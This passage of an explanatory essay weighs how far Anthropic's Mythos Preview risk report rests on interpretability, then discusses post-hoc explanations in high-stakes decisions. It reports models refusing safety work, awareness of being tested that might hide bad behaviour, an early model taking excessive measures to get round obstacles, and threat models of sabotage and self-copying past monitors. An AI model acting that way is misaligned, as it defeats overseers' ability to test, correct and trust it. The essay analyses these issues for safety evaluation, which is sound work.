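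UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused to help with safety work substantially less often than earlier models. This is consistent with a successful fix, but other differences between the models could also explain it. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the effect or say whether its researchers examined the model's internal activity. As with the Russian replies from early versions of Opus 4.6, the finding was useful because it led to training data that people could inspect and change.

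### How much of the Mythos Preview risk report depends on interpretability?

The Mythos Preview risk report considers whether the model might act on its own in ways that make serious harm more likely later, for instance by undermining safety research or copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic concludes that the risk is very low, though higher than for its previous models. It bases this on its judgements that the model is unlikely to attempt such things and that monitoring and security would probably catch or stop it if it did.

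| Anthropic's conclusion | What interpretability contributes | Would it stand without interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models probably had no dangerous hidden goals | Some reassurance from a limited amount of white-box work | Yes. The main reasons are that those models were poor at keeping secrets and showed no warning signs in use |
| The model's awareness of tests probably doesn't undermine the results | An experiment that suppressed this awareness | Mostly for ordinary internal use, but much less for extreme or adversarial situations |
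| Monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehaviour | Little or nothing, because the main monitors read text | Yes |
| The model is unlikely to corrupt the training data of future models | A forecast that better tools will make corrupted models easier to detect | Yes. Anthropic rates this forecast as a weak factor |

The second conclusion depends on interpretability the most. Anthropic's main evidence for it is real use of the model inside the company, which a model can't mistake for a test, whereas it might recognise an artificial scenario as one. But ordinary work rarely includes extreme situations, so the company relies on its audits and the suppression experiment for those. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the experiment would reliably reveal a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. It also didn't run the experiment in its most realistic audits. By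 the six tests, the experiment's evidence has a named use and comes from an intervention, but its error rate is unknown.

The scope of a finding also matters. Anthropic writes in its risk report that the experiment showed no increase in "risk-relevant behavior", although its system card reports more cooperation with misuse. Both can be true because the risk report doesn't cover intentional misuse. Someone who read only the risk report could easily think that suppressing test awareness had made no difference.

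The best-known white-box result is the 29% figure for unspoken suspicion of being tested, which Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* highlighted. Anthropic doesn't mention this figure when explaining why test awareness doesn't undermine its conclusions.

Without any interpretability evidence, the rating would probably still have been "very low", but Anthropic would have had less reason to trust its tests of extreme situations. Ordinary observation did more than interpretability to change the model. The most worrying early behaviour appeared in real work rather than in Anthropic's evaluations. During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes took excessive measures to get round obstacles, so Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this.

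Observed behaviour also led to the later rise in the rating for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the rise to incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic should also be able to raise a model's risk rating based on a white-box finding. If researchers found internal activity linked to sabotage, and strengthening it produced sabotage in realistic settings, the company wouldn't need to wait for an incident. Lowering a rating because a search found nothing is harder to justify, since it would require knowing how often the search detects such activity when it is present. Anthropic hasn't published that rate for its white-box methods.

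### Do post-hoc explanations belong in high-stakes decisions?

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, such as SHAP, applied to a model that people can't read directly. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop using such explanations for high-stakes decisions and choose models simple enough to read. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong.

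Rudin also argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on data with meaningful columns, such as criminal or credit records. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heatmap may highlight the right part of a lung without showing what in that area mattered, and the doctor may assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. They proposed testing outcomes thoroughly instead. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work.

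The trial by Jabbour and colleagues supports this concern, since explanations didn't protect clinicians from a biased model. Ghassemi and colleagues still accept that developers and auditors can use explanations to look for faults in a model.

The case for post-hoc explanations is strongest when they are used to suggest possible faults that someone then tests. In the X-ray study, saliency maps suggested that the text markers were the problem, and tests with edited images confirmed it. Testing on images from elsewhere would have revealed the drop in accuracy without any maps, but not its cause.

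Outcome testing can also miss a fault. A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have done well on past records from any hospital that gave asthma patients intensive care. The error would have appeared only once doctors acted on the predictions, harming patients. In this case, understanding the model was safer than testing its accuracy, but that understanding came from models that people could read, which also supports Rudin's argument.

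Readable models also have limits. A bank could see how much weight a simple loan formula gives to account history, but it would still have to compare outcomes between groups to check whether account history is a proxy for national origin. No readable model can currently do what a large language model does. Outcome tests are less reliable for a language model that can recognise them, which is a good reason to keep developing white-box methods. For now, though, when these methods find no problem, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

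The invented bank's model uses only four features, so the bank should first find out whether an additive model would be about as accurate. If so, the bank could give applicants exact reasons without defending a choice of explanation method. If it keeps the complex model, its analysts can use SHAP to decide which faults to test for, but the risk committee should base the launch decision on the results of those tests.
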